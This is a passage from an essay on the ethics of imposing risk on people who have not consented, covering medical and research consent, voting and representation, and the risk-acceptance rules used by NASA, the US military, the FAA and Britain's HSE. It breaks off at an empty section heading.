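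The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that medical consent has to be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. The doctor discloses the main risks and alternatives, and the patient ideally understands them. Nobody may coerce her, which roughly means threatening to make her seriously worse off unless she agrees. She may refuse treatment even if every doctor recommends it. For example, a Jehovah's Witness of sound mind may turn down a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if she will die without it. A patient may also change her mind after agreeing several times.

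Informed consent works imperfectly even with one patient. Many people who join drug trials don't grasp that they may get a placebo, or that the trial aims to produce knowledge rather than to treat them. A form that lists every serious risk can be so long that people understand less. Some philosophers think consent is still valid if the researchers gave people a fair chance to understand. A doctor who notices that a patient is confused can at least explain again, but the operator of a power station can hardly do that for a million residents.

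Refusal is a bigger obstacle than confusion. Suppose the operator asks everyone in the valley from the earlier example, and each resident has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all n residents agree is then 0.999 to the power n, which is about 37% for 1,000 people, 0.005% for 10,000, and effectively zero for a million. Some people may refuse even though they don't mind the smoke, because they want a share of the gains. The station's benefits exceed its costs by $2 billion, and anyone whose signature the operator needed could hold out for a large part of that.

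Sometimes it is impossible to respect everyone's veto. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, imagines a person who would slightly endanger a pedestrian by going for a drive, but would slightly raise the chance of the floor collapsing onto the neighbour downstairs by staying at home. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both refuse, the person has no option left. Dropping the veto avoids this problem but makes "consent" a misleading word. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out of it.

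Asking for consent also comes late in the process. A patient says yes or no to an operation that a surgeon has already chosen. Residents may care more about whether the operator could build the station elsewhere or fit better filters, and they can influence that only if they take part before the proposal is finished.

### The person who did not join the study

Medical researchers expose both participants and outsiders to risks but treat the two groups very differently. In some HIV studies, participants stop taking their medication so that researchers can see whether the virus comes back. If it does, a participant may infect a sexual partner, which has happened at least once. The participant is told about the risks, agrees to them and may have some prospect of remission. According to *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption*, the partner is normally told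 nothing, cannot benefit directly, and is not always offered drugs that prevent infection.

In the United States, researchers generally need a participant's consent even for minor risks. But Steel notes that current regulations set no specific limit on risks to bystanders and do not require their consent. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, recommends that ethics boards identify such risks and try to reduce them when they exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. A board may arrange to warn the people exposed, or decide that a warning is impracticable or would harm the participant.

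Others would protect bystanders more strictly than participants. Some American scientists wanted to study the Zika virus by deliberately infecting volunteers, who might have passed it on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an ethics report, which concluded that risks to third parties had to be close to zero, because third parties generally could not know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. The NIH put the trial on hold, according to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*.

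A study participant and a bystander have the same interest in not catching a disease, so the harm alone cannot justify treating them differently. One plausible reason to do so is that researchers use the participant's body to find something out, while the danger to the bystander is a side effect, like the danger from driving. This may explain why a participant can refuse to take part but a bystander cannot stop the study. It does not justify failing to warn the bystander, who could often protect herself if she knew about the danger.

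Research ethics mostly relies on others to keep the risk low for people outside a study. Governments do much the same when they change traffic rules. These changes can affect who lives and dies on a large scale, but hardly anyone thinks every road user must agree to them first.

### Inferring consent and buying it

Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* considers whether a weaker kind of consent could work for projects that deliberately alter the climate. Nobody could ask everyone on Earth about such a project, and people who refused could not opt out of some projects. One could instead infer consent from what people do, or from what they would agree to if asked.

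A patient who silently holds out her arm when a nurse approaches with a needle gives tacit consent, because she can see the needle, both of them know what the gesture means, and she can easily pull her arm away. Residents who stay near a power station may not know what is in the smoke. They could lose their jobs and friends by moving, and no convention treats keeping one's house as agreeing to whatever the neighbours do. If staying put counted as consent, a hospital could enrol patients in a risky trial because they had not left their beds. Using a product such as electricity is slightly better evidence of consent, unless there is only one supplier. A willing customer still consents only for herself, not for others exposed to the risk.

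Another approach is to infer consent from the other risks people accept. If a woman takes up a hobby with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, perhaps she doesn't object to the same risk from smoke. Wong points out that this assumes that different risks can be compared objectively, and that people's values stay the same over time and from one part of life to another. It would also let anyone who claimed to know the right comparison decide for everybody else. The woman also chose her hobby because she enjoys it, and she can give it up.

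Hypothetical consent is more plausible for an unconscious patient. Doctors give her emergency treatment because she would presumably agree to it, and they have no time to find out. But the residents of the valley can be asked, and guessing their answer is a poor substitute. Even when most people would agree to something, such as a life-saving transfusion, a Jehovah's Witness is still entitled to refuse it.

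Philosophers also use hypothetical consent to ask what rational people would agree to under fair conditions, as John Rawls does in *A Theory of Justice*. Hansson (2004) objects in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that rational people would not all follow the same rule for decisions about risk. In the valley, one resident might compare averages and accept the power station, since she expects to gain $3,000 and lose $1,000. Another might care most about avoiding the worst outcome and refuse, because dying from the smoke is worse than any electricity bill. Neither is obviously irrational. If we stipulated that everybody follows the first rule, they would all agree, but the rule alone would determine the decision and the imagined agreement would add nothing.

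Money can buy actual consent. If a coastal resident understands the risk and freely accepts $1,500 to bear it, she has little to complain about. This differs from paying full compensation without asking, the practice Nozick criticised, because she can turn the money down. But she must still have clean air if she refuses. If she will breathe the smoke either way, taking the money doesn't show that she consents to the risk.

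It is less clear whether consent is valid when the people who sell are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers think his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient may have no decent alternative to a very unpleasant drug either, and people still think she can consent to it. One answer is that consent fails only if the offer unfairly takes options away. On that view, a poor community could validly sell its clean air, though the price might be unfairly low and the operator would have a reason to look for the poorest coast.

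Payment also binds only the people who accept it. If 990,000 of the coast's million residents take the money, the smoke will still reach the other 10,000. The deal could cover them only if the residents had some way of deciding as a group.

### Votes, representatives and experts

Suppose that 60% of the valley's residents vote for the power station. The other 40% have not consented to it. Even a vote in favor differs from a patient's consent, because a patient can usually withdraw consent at any time, while a voter cannot take back her vote after the count.

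One reason to let the majority decide is that it may be more likely to be right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of finding the correct answer, a large group will very probably find it by majority vote. If 10,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about that often. If the voters all rely on the operator's estimate of the danger, they aren't judging independently, and their votes together contain little more information than one. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it doesn't help people settle whether savings for the valley are worth deaths on the coast.

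Most decisions about risk never go to a public vote, and Steel thinks they needn't. On this view, communities have a right to decide what happens around them, and in a democracy they exercise it through elections, laws and officials who ultimately answer to them. Researchers who follow the law therefore have the community's permission. Consulting people directly may improve the quality of that permission, but the permission doesn't depend on it.

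This seems right for familiar risks such as traffic, but too permissive for dangers that lawmakers have never considered. American research rules contain little about bystanders. Steel's reasoning implies that a researcher who follows those rules has all the permission needed from the community, even if no legislator ever thought about the people exposed. Steel could reply that a legislature with the power to act makes a choice when it does nothing. That reply is fair once there has been some public debate, but soon after a new danger appears, it would let whoever acts first treat everyone else's ignorance as permission.

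Elections are also a blunt way to decide about a particular danger. A woman who votes for a candidate because of his tax policy may help to approve a power station that she opposes. For advanced AI, Häggström therefore asks for elections in which its risks are central to the campaign and voters are well informed about them. Demanding this for every power station would be excessive, but somebody with authority should at least have considered the particular danger.

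Legislators cannot assess the risks of every chimney and vaccine themselves, so they leave many of these decisions to expert agencies. Patients also delegate decisions to their doctors. Bioethicists usually object to giving a doctor unlimited authority, but it is easier to accept if the patient can withdraw it at any time. Similarly, legislators should be able to limit what an agency may allow and to overrule it.

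An agency's expertise also covers only part of the decision. Plato compared government to medicine and thought people should submit to whoever is able to govern, as the sick submit to a physician. An agency may well be better than the residents at estimating that the smoke will kill one person in 10,000, but it is no better than they are at judging whether cheaper electricity is worth that risk.

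### Why should the losers accept the result?

None of these procedures produces consent in the medical sense, but democratic approval might give a government the right to decide without everyone's consent. The residents disagree, but they need one decision for the whole valley. Doing nothing would also harm people if it meant keeping a dirtier station or going without power. If all the residents have an equal say under fair rules, no one's judgement outranks anyone else's, whereas letting one resident block the station would put her judgement above all the others'. A resident who loses the vote can still call the decision a mistake, but she can't complain that the others counted her opinion for less than their own.

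This argument has force, but an equal share of a million votes gives each person little control, and some people lose every time. Losers have more reason to accept a result if officials have to explain their decisions and can lose office over them, if the losers can keep campaigning, and if a later majority can reverse the decision. The valley can close its power station, although it can't undo the deaths the smoke has already caused. But it may be impossible to recall genetically modified mosquitoes once they have bred in the wild. The majority that approves their release decides for all later majorities as well, so a narrow win at one election seems too weak a basis for releasing them.

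### Can the majority vote to endanger a few?

Hansson gives the example of a serious gas leak at a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 people nearby to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Sending in the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas. If everyone voted out of self-interest, he would lose by 10,000 to 1, even though he had as much say as anyone else. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may still refuse to send him, since doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The repairman may volunteer to take the risk, but his neighbours can't consent to it for him by voting.

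But a complete ban on endangering minorities would go too far. Any new road or hospital exposes some people to more danger than others, and in an epidemic a government may force people into isolation. A majority has a much stronger claim when people on both sides of the vote share the danger and the savings, as they would if the smoke stayed in the valley. Suppose instead that the smoke blows to the coast, where only 400,000 people live, and both places vote together. The valley would win by a million votes to 400,000, but a fair count doesn't make it acceptable for about 40 people on the coast to die so that each person in the valley can save $3,000.

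Steel agrees that a state cannot give permission on behalf of a community it plainly abuses or ignores, but wants to keep this exception narrow. Every state contains marginalised groups, so if their existence were enough to cancel a government's authority, no real government could validly regulate food, traffic or building.

Not every inequality should disqualify a public decision to accept a risk, but the state's general authority doesn't cover every dangerous decision. A government might have the right to tax an unpopular minority but no right to put a toxic plant next to that minority's homes. Health authorities in democratic countries have approved the mistreatment of politically powerless groups. As SACHRP notes, the US government made reparations to the infected partners and children of subjects in the Tuskegee syphilis studies, although these partners and children had never been research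 subjects themselves. An election does less to justify a risk when the risk is graver and the people who bear it have less power.

### Who belongs to the public?

The discussion so far has mostly taken the size of the electorate as given. The "all affected" principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which extends Jonker's demand about risky decisions to decisions of every kind. It explains why people on the coast should have a say about smoke from the valley. Wong reports that the Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposals for governing geoengineering, appeal to this idea.

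Somebody must decide who is affected before anyone can vote, but the answer may depend on which option wins. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. A short chimney would endanger only the valley's million people, while the taller one described earlier would spread the risk thinly over 100 million, including them. Limiting the vote to the affected people would therefore require knowing the chimney's height already. Including everyone whom any of the options might affect would satisfy the principle, but it could leave the people most at risk worse off, because the 99 million outsiders could outvote the valley and choose the short chimney to keep all the smoke away from themselves.

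The principle also sets no clear limit on who counts as affected. Steel discusses a French trial in which gay men took an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The participants consented, but the trial could also affect other gay men, for instance by making bacteria resistant to the drug. Resistant bacteria could then spread to anyone in France who is sexually active. Steel argues that "everyone potentially affected", taken literally, plausibly includes nearly every living and future person.

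One could instead give people a say in proportion to what they have at stake. People facing a grave danger might get a veto, those with less at stake a vote, and those barely affected only a right to information. This would keep the 99 million outsiders from outvoting the valley. It would also make it politically important how stakes are measured, and the operator would have a reason to dispute every figure. Still, a rough boundary seems better than one that leaves out people who are in obvious danger.

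Steel thinks democratic states are the best answer we have, because they bring together the widest range of interests through procedures that people broadly trust. But this answer does not help foreigners. If the coast is in another country, its people cannot vote in the valley's elections, and the valley's politicians lose little by ignoring them. Their own government could agree on their behalf if it genuinely represents them. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Probably no existing institution fits that description for the whole world.

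Some foreigners also live under governments that cannot speak for them. Steel compares such people to an unconscious patient without a family. Her doctors should wait if she will probably wake up soon and the choice depends on her values, but they should go ahead if delay would harm her and hardly anyone would object to the treatment. Steel would therefore allow research on roof coatings that keep houses cool, even where nobody can give permission for the community. The analogy does not justify endangering foreigners for one's own benefit, because doctors may treat an unconscious patient only for her own good.

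Children cannot give valid consent either, and *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats research on them as one case of the wider problem of imposing risks without consent. Parents normally decide for a child with her interests in mind, but that doesn't obviously entitle them to trade her safety for cheaper electricity. Children also cannot vote, though they may live with the results longest. They therefore need protection that does not depend on winning a vote, such as a smoke limit that is safe for a child's lungs and not only for an average adult's.

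Future people do not exist yet, so they cannot take part at all, and Wong calls obtaining their explicit consent an impossible requirement. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict germ-line genetic engineering, which makes changes that later generations inherit. If that is correct, other duties, such as the duty not to cause serious harm, must still limit what living people may do to future people.

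The living also have a conflict of interest, because they can take the benefits now and leave the danger to future people. An official could speak for future people at a hearing, but they could never dismiss her for doing it badly. Keeping decisions reversible may help them more, because it would leave them some choice about the risks they inherit.

### Conditions for authorisation

A public cannot consent to a risk as a patient can, but it can authorise one. Most of the theories above agree better on what this takes than on why, although someone who only adds up costs and benefits would reject at least the fifth condition below. In medicine, the need for full informed consent grows with the danger, with how far the choice depends on personal values, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest. It makes sense to apply these conditions more strictly for the same reasons:

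1. The people at risk can find out what might happen to them, how likely it is and what nobody knows, early enough to object or protect themselves.
2. Somebody independent of the risk-imposer has considered this particular danger and had the power to say no.
3. Whoever gives permission answers to the people at risk, who have a fair and equal chance to influence the decision while it is still open.
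4. Someone speaks for foreigners, children and future people, and they get at least the same protection from harm as voters do.
5. Nobody has to bear a grave risk mainly for other people's benefit without her own agreement, except perhaps in an emergency. People who bear smaller risks share in the benefits or receive compensation.
6. Somebody keeps checking the risk and can stop the activity if it turns out to be worse than expected. If stopping would come too late to prevent the harm, the evidence of safety has to be much stronger before anyone starts.

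## How do space and military programmes treat outsiders?

Engineers who build rockets and weapons cannot remove every danger, so somebody has to formally accept the remaining risk. NASA and the US armed forces have written rules about who may accept it and whose agreement that person needs first. The rules are much clearer about people inside a programme than about people outside it.

### Whose agreement NASA asks for

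NASA's safety policy (2008) required several people to approve a decision that left someone in danger. A technical authority assessed the risk independently, the safety office decided whether it was low enough for anyone to accept, and the programme's manager formally accepted it. NASA also required consent from "the actual risk taker and an appropriate member of his/her supervisory chain". The risk taker is the person who might get hurt, such as an astronaut or a test pilot.

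The policy required the supervisor's agreement as well because an astronaut who has trained for years for one flight may find it hard to turn down, even if it is too dangerous. This may look paternalistic, but the supervisor could only veto her participation, since the policy also required her to volunteer.

People who live near a launch site have not volunteered to be put at risk. The 2008 policy named NASA's head, the Administrator, as the official who consents "on behalf of the general public". The director of a NASA centre had this role instead for dangers at or near the centre, and the commander of a launch range had it for dangers from the range's operations.

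NPD 8700.1F replaced this policy in 2022. NASA (2022) now asks for authorisation or consent from "an authorized official representing entities exposed to potential harm". No official has to agree if consent "is established by adherence to applicable standards or policy". Outsiders gain little from the change, even though the rule covers everyone exposed to harm, because the Administrator and the centre directors already consented for them and still do.

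The policy has changed more for insiders. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) no longer requires an astronaut's consent; an official spokesperson and her supervisors consent on her behalf. But employees may refuse any work whose risk of death or serious injury they find unacceptable, so an astronaut can still keep herself out of danger in a way that a family near the launch pad cannot.

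The exception for standards is probably the most important part of the new wording for the public. It makes more sense as a standing authorisation than as a form of consent, because people cannot agree to a standard they have never heard of. Governments set a speed limit once instead of approving every journey, and NASA could likewise treat a launch as authorised if it keeps within accepted limits, though a great deal would then depend on who wrote the standard.

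The Administrator also has a conflict of interest, because she speaks for the public while running the agency that wants to launch. She answers to an elected president, so she has a better claim to represent Americans than a company director does, including one who approves an AI model. Still, the people under the flight path did not choose her and cannot dismiss her.

NASA has some internal checks. Its technical authorities must agree or disagree with each important decision to accept a safety risk. They must consider separately whether the technical case is adequate and whether the manager has the authority to accept a risk of that size. NASA also makes one named person accountable for each acceptance, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by attributing the decision to a committee.

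Under older rules from NASA (2017), staff had to eliminate risks to the public or, if they could not, protect people by keeping them away or by other means. A centre director could relax the public safety requirements for visitors and journalists on site, but only if they faced no more risk than employees who were not involved in the operation. NASA explained that some employees face unusual dangers but understand them from experience and behave cautiously, whereas a visitor may not know when or how to be cautious. On this reasoning, outsiders need more protection partly because they know less, not only because they have not consented.

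### A veto for the people who use the weapon

The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, sorts risks into four levels by probability and severity. The current edition dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Under Defense Department policy, a programme's manager may accept low and medium risks. The decision to accept a serious risk goes up to the program executive officer, and for a high risk it goes to the still more senior component acquisition executive.

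The two highest levels of risk require both a senior official's approval and the agreement of a "user representative", who speaks for the people who will operate and maintain the system. Under the standard reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, this representative "shall provide formal concurrence before all Serious and High risk acceptance decisions". If accidents later show that a danger is greater than the engineers thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

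This falls short of individual consent, since a mechanic may disagree with the person who represents her. But it gives the users as a group the power to stop a decision, which most people who bear risks don't have.

If a new missile might go astray during a test and hit a village, the danger to the villagers counts as part of the risk, and may mean that a more senior official has to decide whether to accept it. The users' representative must then concur on behalf of the crew who fire the missile, but the acceptance rule does not require anybody to do so for the villagers. They depend on the care of officials whose main job is to supply the armed forces with weapons.

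### Passengers sign a form and neighbours get a limit

US rules for commercial spaceflight separate insiders from outsiders more sharply. The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* lets a company fly a passenger only if it has told her in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and she has consented in writing. Before taking her money, the company must also tell her that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The regulation on passenger consent, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the company to tell her that some hazards are unknown and that she may die.

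The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial human spaceflights, checks the consent forms before launch and requires a successful test flight before any passenger goes up, as FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains. But until January 2028, Congress lets the FAA restrict a design or practice to protect the people on board only if that design or practice has already caused a serious or fatal injury on such a flight, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The law puts no such restriction on rules that protect the public.

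Spaceflight passengers give fairly good consent. They can stay at home and suffer nothing worse than disappointment, and nobody else's refusal affects them. Their information is limited, though, because a new vehicle has hardly any safety record to disclose.

People on the ground sign nothing, but the operator may not launch if the risk exceeds any of the numerical limits that protect them. These limits are in *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, and were up to date in August 2026. In these limits, a casualty means a death or a serious injury.

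| Who is at risk | Limit for each person, per launch | Limit for the whole group, per launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | None, but written consent | None |
| People working on other operations at or near the site | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Everyone else on the ground or at sea | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty | 0.0001 expected casualties |

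A separate limit for aircraft caps the chance of a hit by dangerous debris at 1 in a million. The middle row suggests that the FAA, like NASA, expects people who work around rockets to put up with more danger than strangers do.

The group limit closes the loophole in McCarthy's example of the chemical poured into a river. Under the individual limit alone, a rocket could lawfully expose 100 million people to a 1 in a million risk each, for an expected 100 casualties per launch. The group limit prevents this by capping the total risk, however many people share it. If more than 100 people share the risk equally, the group limit is stricter than the individual limit.

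### A launch that only its passengers may accept

Imagine a new rocket that has flown twice without failing and is about to carry six passengers. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) reports that one standard method gives such a vehicle a 0.28 probability of failing on its next flight. If half of all failures would kill everyone on board, each passenger has a 14% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 0.84. Once all six have read the documents and signed, this risk is not a legal reason to stop the flight.

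Suppose that 20,000 people live under the flight path, and that a failure would cause 0.001 expected casualties among them. The expected number of casualties per launch is 0.28 × 0.001 = 0.00028, nearly three times the group limit, so the operator may not launch. This is true even though each resident, if they share the risk equally, has only about a 1 in 71 million chance of being hurt, far below the individual limit. The law lets six people accept 0.84 expected deaths among themselves, but neither they nor the company can accept a number 3,000 times smaller on behalf of the residents.

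If the operator moves the launch to an emptier coast, where a failure would cause 0.0003 expected casualties among the public, the expected public casualties for the flight as a whole fall to 0.000084. The flight then becomes legal, although the passengers' risk is still 14%.

The FAA has waived the group limit. By law it may do so only if the waiver serves the public interest and does not jeopardise public safety. A further rule requires operators to guard against very harmful accidents. They can fit a system that ends the flight before the rocket endangers people, demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, however unlikely that failure is.

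All these calculations are quite uncertain. For the rocket in the example, the FAA gives about a 20% chance that the true probability of failure is at least double the estimate. Experience will not correct such errors quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) found that no commercial human spaceflight had killed a passenger or a member of the public by May 2025, although a test flight killed one crew member in 2014. This record is reassuring, but it would look roughly the same if the risk to the public were well above the limit. If every operation carried ten times the permitted group risk, a year with about 200 of them would still have around an 80% chance of no public casualties.

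### Who chose one in ten thousand?

The limit of 0.0001 expected casualties came from organisations that launch rockets. They impose the risk themselves, though they were unusually well informed about it. The Air Force had long allowed 0.00003 from each type of hazard. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, it decided it could allow 0.0001 for debris, toxic gas and blast combined without harming public safety. NASA adopted the same limit that year, and the FAA followed in 2016 for commercial launches.

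The public had a chance to object when the FAA published its proposal in July 2014 and took comments for three months. It received nine, seven from companies and two from individuals. Blue Origin, the rocket company, wanted a limit ten times higher and pointed out that government ranges had sometimes waived their own rules to that extent. The FAA refused because too few launches had exceeded 0.0001 to justify the change.

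ACTA, another of the companies, objected that the new limit was laxer than it looked because the FAA would round results to one significant figure, so 0.000149 would count as 0.0001. The FAA answered that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. That is a fair point about measurement, but the agency could have dealt with the same uncertainty by rounding up.

One individual asked the FAA to raise the limit only if it found that the higher limit still protected the public adequately. The agency replied that the law lets it regulate launches only as far as necessary, and that the available data did not justify anything stricter than the Air Force and NASA standard. This puts the burden of proof on those who want more protection. The FAA also has a legal duty to promote commercial launches, so it too has a conflict of interest.

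The limit is still defensible. Congress gave the FAA its powers, the agency explained its reasoning in public, and 0.0001 is a small number. If this counts as public authorisation, it protects people well but gave them little say. Hardly anyone outside the industry took part, and the FAA did not ask people under flight paths what they thought the benefits of spaceflight were worth.

The next revision of the limits may have the same problem. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), whose members came from industry, universities, non-profit organisations and other groups with launch expertise, recommended that the FAA consider raising the limits. It argued that they are more than 15 years old and may hold back launches, and that operators now have to count some risks to ships towards the same limits. These are reasonable grounds for a review, but the committee's test was whether the limits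 are "no more restrictive than necessary", and people who bear the risk might have chosen a different test.

The rules also set no limit on the combined risk from all operations. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year and forecasts 507 a year by 2036, according to Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. If each one used its full allowance, expected public casualties would rise from about 0.02 to 0.05 a year, or from one every 49 years to one every 20, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. Most operations probably use much less than their allowance. The FAA suggested an annual risk budget to the committee, loosely similar to the yearly limits regulators often set for fixed plants, but the members could not agree on it.

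Some dangers do not count towards the limits. A spacecraft that breaks down in orbit may later fall to Earth out of control and hurt people below, but the FAA said in 2016 that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

The FAA's risk limits cover "all members of the public", including people in the other countries that American rockets often fly over. For one SpaceX launch, two accepted methods gave probabilities of failure over Eurasia that differed by about 40%. People there get the same numerical protection as Americans, but they cannot vote for the Congress or the president that the FAA answers to.

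## Who sets the limit for hazardous plants?

A chemical works or nuclear power station endangers the same neighbours for decades, far longer than the few minutes for which a rocket endangers the people below it. A public body decides, without asking each neighbour for consent, how much risk the operator may impose, and the operator has to show that the plant is safe enough. Because this limit takes the place of the neighbours' consent, it matters who sets it and how.

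### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most dangerous work in Britain. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE would rule out an activity in the top, "unacceptable" region unless the operator could make it safer or there were exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" region are so small that HSE would not usually press for more precautions. People put up with risks in the middle, "tolerable" region for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods. Operators must assess these tolerable risks properly, review them periodically and keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

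HSE sets the upper boundary for the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. Someone who lived for 50 years beside a plant at the upper boundary for the public would have about a 0.5% chance of dying because of it. That boundary applies to each plant separately, so a family near three such plants could face three times that risk.

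To check a plant against these figures, engineers usually estimate the risk to an imaginary person in an unfavourable position. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, or someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the most contaminated local food. Most real neighbours therefore face less risk than the estimate. HSE also concedes that the upper limits rarely constrain industry, because most British industries keep risks well below them. In mining and quarrying, for example, about 1 in 14,600 workers died at work in 1999/2000.

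HSE has a separate criterion for societal risk. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Because this limit applies to each site separately, if Britain had 100 sites exactly at the limit, it could expect such an accident about once every 50 years.

HSE advises councils against most new housing near a hazardous plant where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000. It tolerates up to ten times that risk for people who already live near a plant, because refusing permission for a house costs much less than making an old plant safer. This makes economic sense, but existing residents may reasonably ask why their safety is worth less.

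### Where the British figures came from

The figures date from a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, wrote in his 1986 report that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and he asked HSE to publish guidelines that people could discuss. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Its director general chaired the working group that produced the document, which included safety and radiation specialists, a psychologist and the chairman of an industrial gas company.

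HSE set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, because that was the most that any large group of British workers, such as coal-face miners or roofers, ordinarily accepted. It thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000. It noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

Wong's objection to inferring consent from the other risks people accept applies to this reasoning. A roofer gets paid and can look for another job, while someone who lives beside a reactor may benefit from it no more than people 100 miles away. HSE allowed for this difference by making the public limit ten times stricter, but no calculation shows that the right factor is ten rather than three or a hundred.

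The public had a chance to object. HSE invited comments and published all of them in November 1988. Another inspector, Michael Barnes, then examined the document at an inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point. Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could broadly achieve it.

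The societal criterion has a more political origin. Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had several hazardous installations close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE used that judgement to set its limit for major industrial sites elsewhere. Ministers had authority to decide about Canvey Island, but their decision may not show what people near other sites would tolerate.

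### How much must an operator spend to save a life?

ALARP comes from a court rather than a regulator. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner may therefore have to take a precaution that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

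HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. The second example is obvious only if the explosion is reasonably likely. If it had a one in a million chance of ever happening, the spending would come to nearly £7 billion for each death averted. HSE acknowledges that these decisions are harder when the chance of harm is remote.

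For harder cases, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline trade association's draft summary of HSE's views, gives a formula. An operator need not adopt a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 neighbours. Gas detectors and automatic valves costing £1.5 million in total would reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000 a year for the plant's remaining 40 years. *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update* (Goodfellow, 2025) values preventing a fatality at about £2 million in today's money.

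| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths averted per year | (1/20,000 − 1/100,000) × 100 | 0.004 |
| Deaths averted in 40 years | 0.004 × 40 | 0.16 |
| Value of the deaths averted | 0.16 × £2 million | £320,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | £1.5 million ÷ £320,000 | 4.7 |

The valves cost almost five times what they are worth, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. The law may still require them, depending on the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for the factor, and its inspectors start from rules of thumb that it gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Each neighbour's risk here is half the tolerable maximum, so a factor near 10 seems right, and the operator should install the valves. With a factor of 2, the operator could refuse to spend more than £640,000. HSE would also discount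 future safety benefits by about 1.5% a year, which raises the ratio of cost to benefit to about 6 but doesn't change the answer.

The £2 million reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, about £20 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, not the price of anyone's life. HSE took its original benchmark from the government department that appraised road safety schemes. Residents might reasonably want a higher figure for a danger they did not choose, but so far HSE has made an exception only for cancer, for which it doubled the value in 2001.

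The answer also depends heavily on the operator's own estimate of the danger. If the operator put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000, and thought the valves would reduce it to 1 in 500,000, the benefit would fall to £64,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit would rise to 23, so the valves would no longer be compulsory. HSE therefore expects operators to show how the result changes under different assumptions, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving out a precaution. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide, adds that inspectors ignore whether an operator can afford a measure.

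Most decisions never reach this stage, because an operator can usually satisfy HSE by following established good practice. HSE works with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and other specialists to determine what counts as good practice. Its examples of these groups do not include people who live near the plants.

The ALARP duty is separate from the three regions. ONR points out that an operator can do everything reasonably practicable and still leave an unacceptable risk, or can break the law by leaving out a cheap precaution even when the plant's risk is broadly acceptable. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guideline for the regulator, whereas ALARP is a legal duty that courts ultimately interpret.

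### One town under three countries' figures

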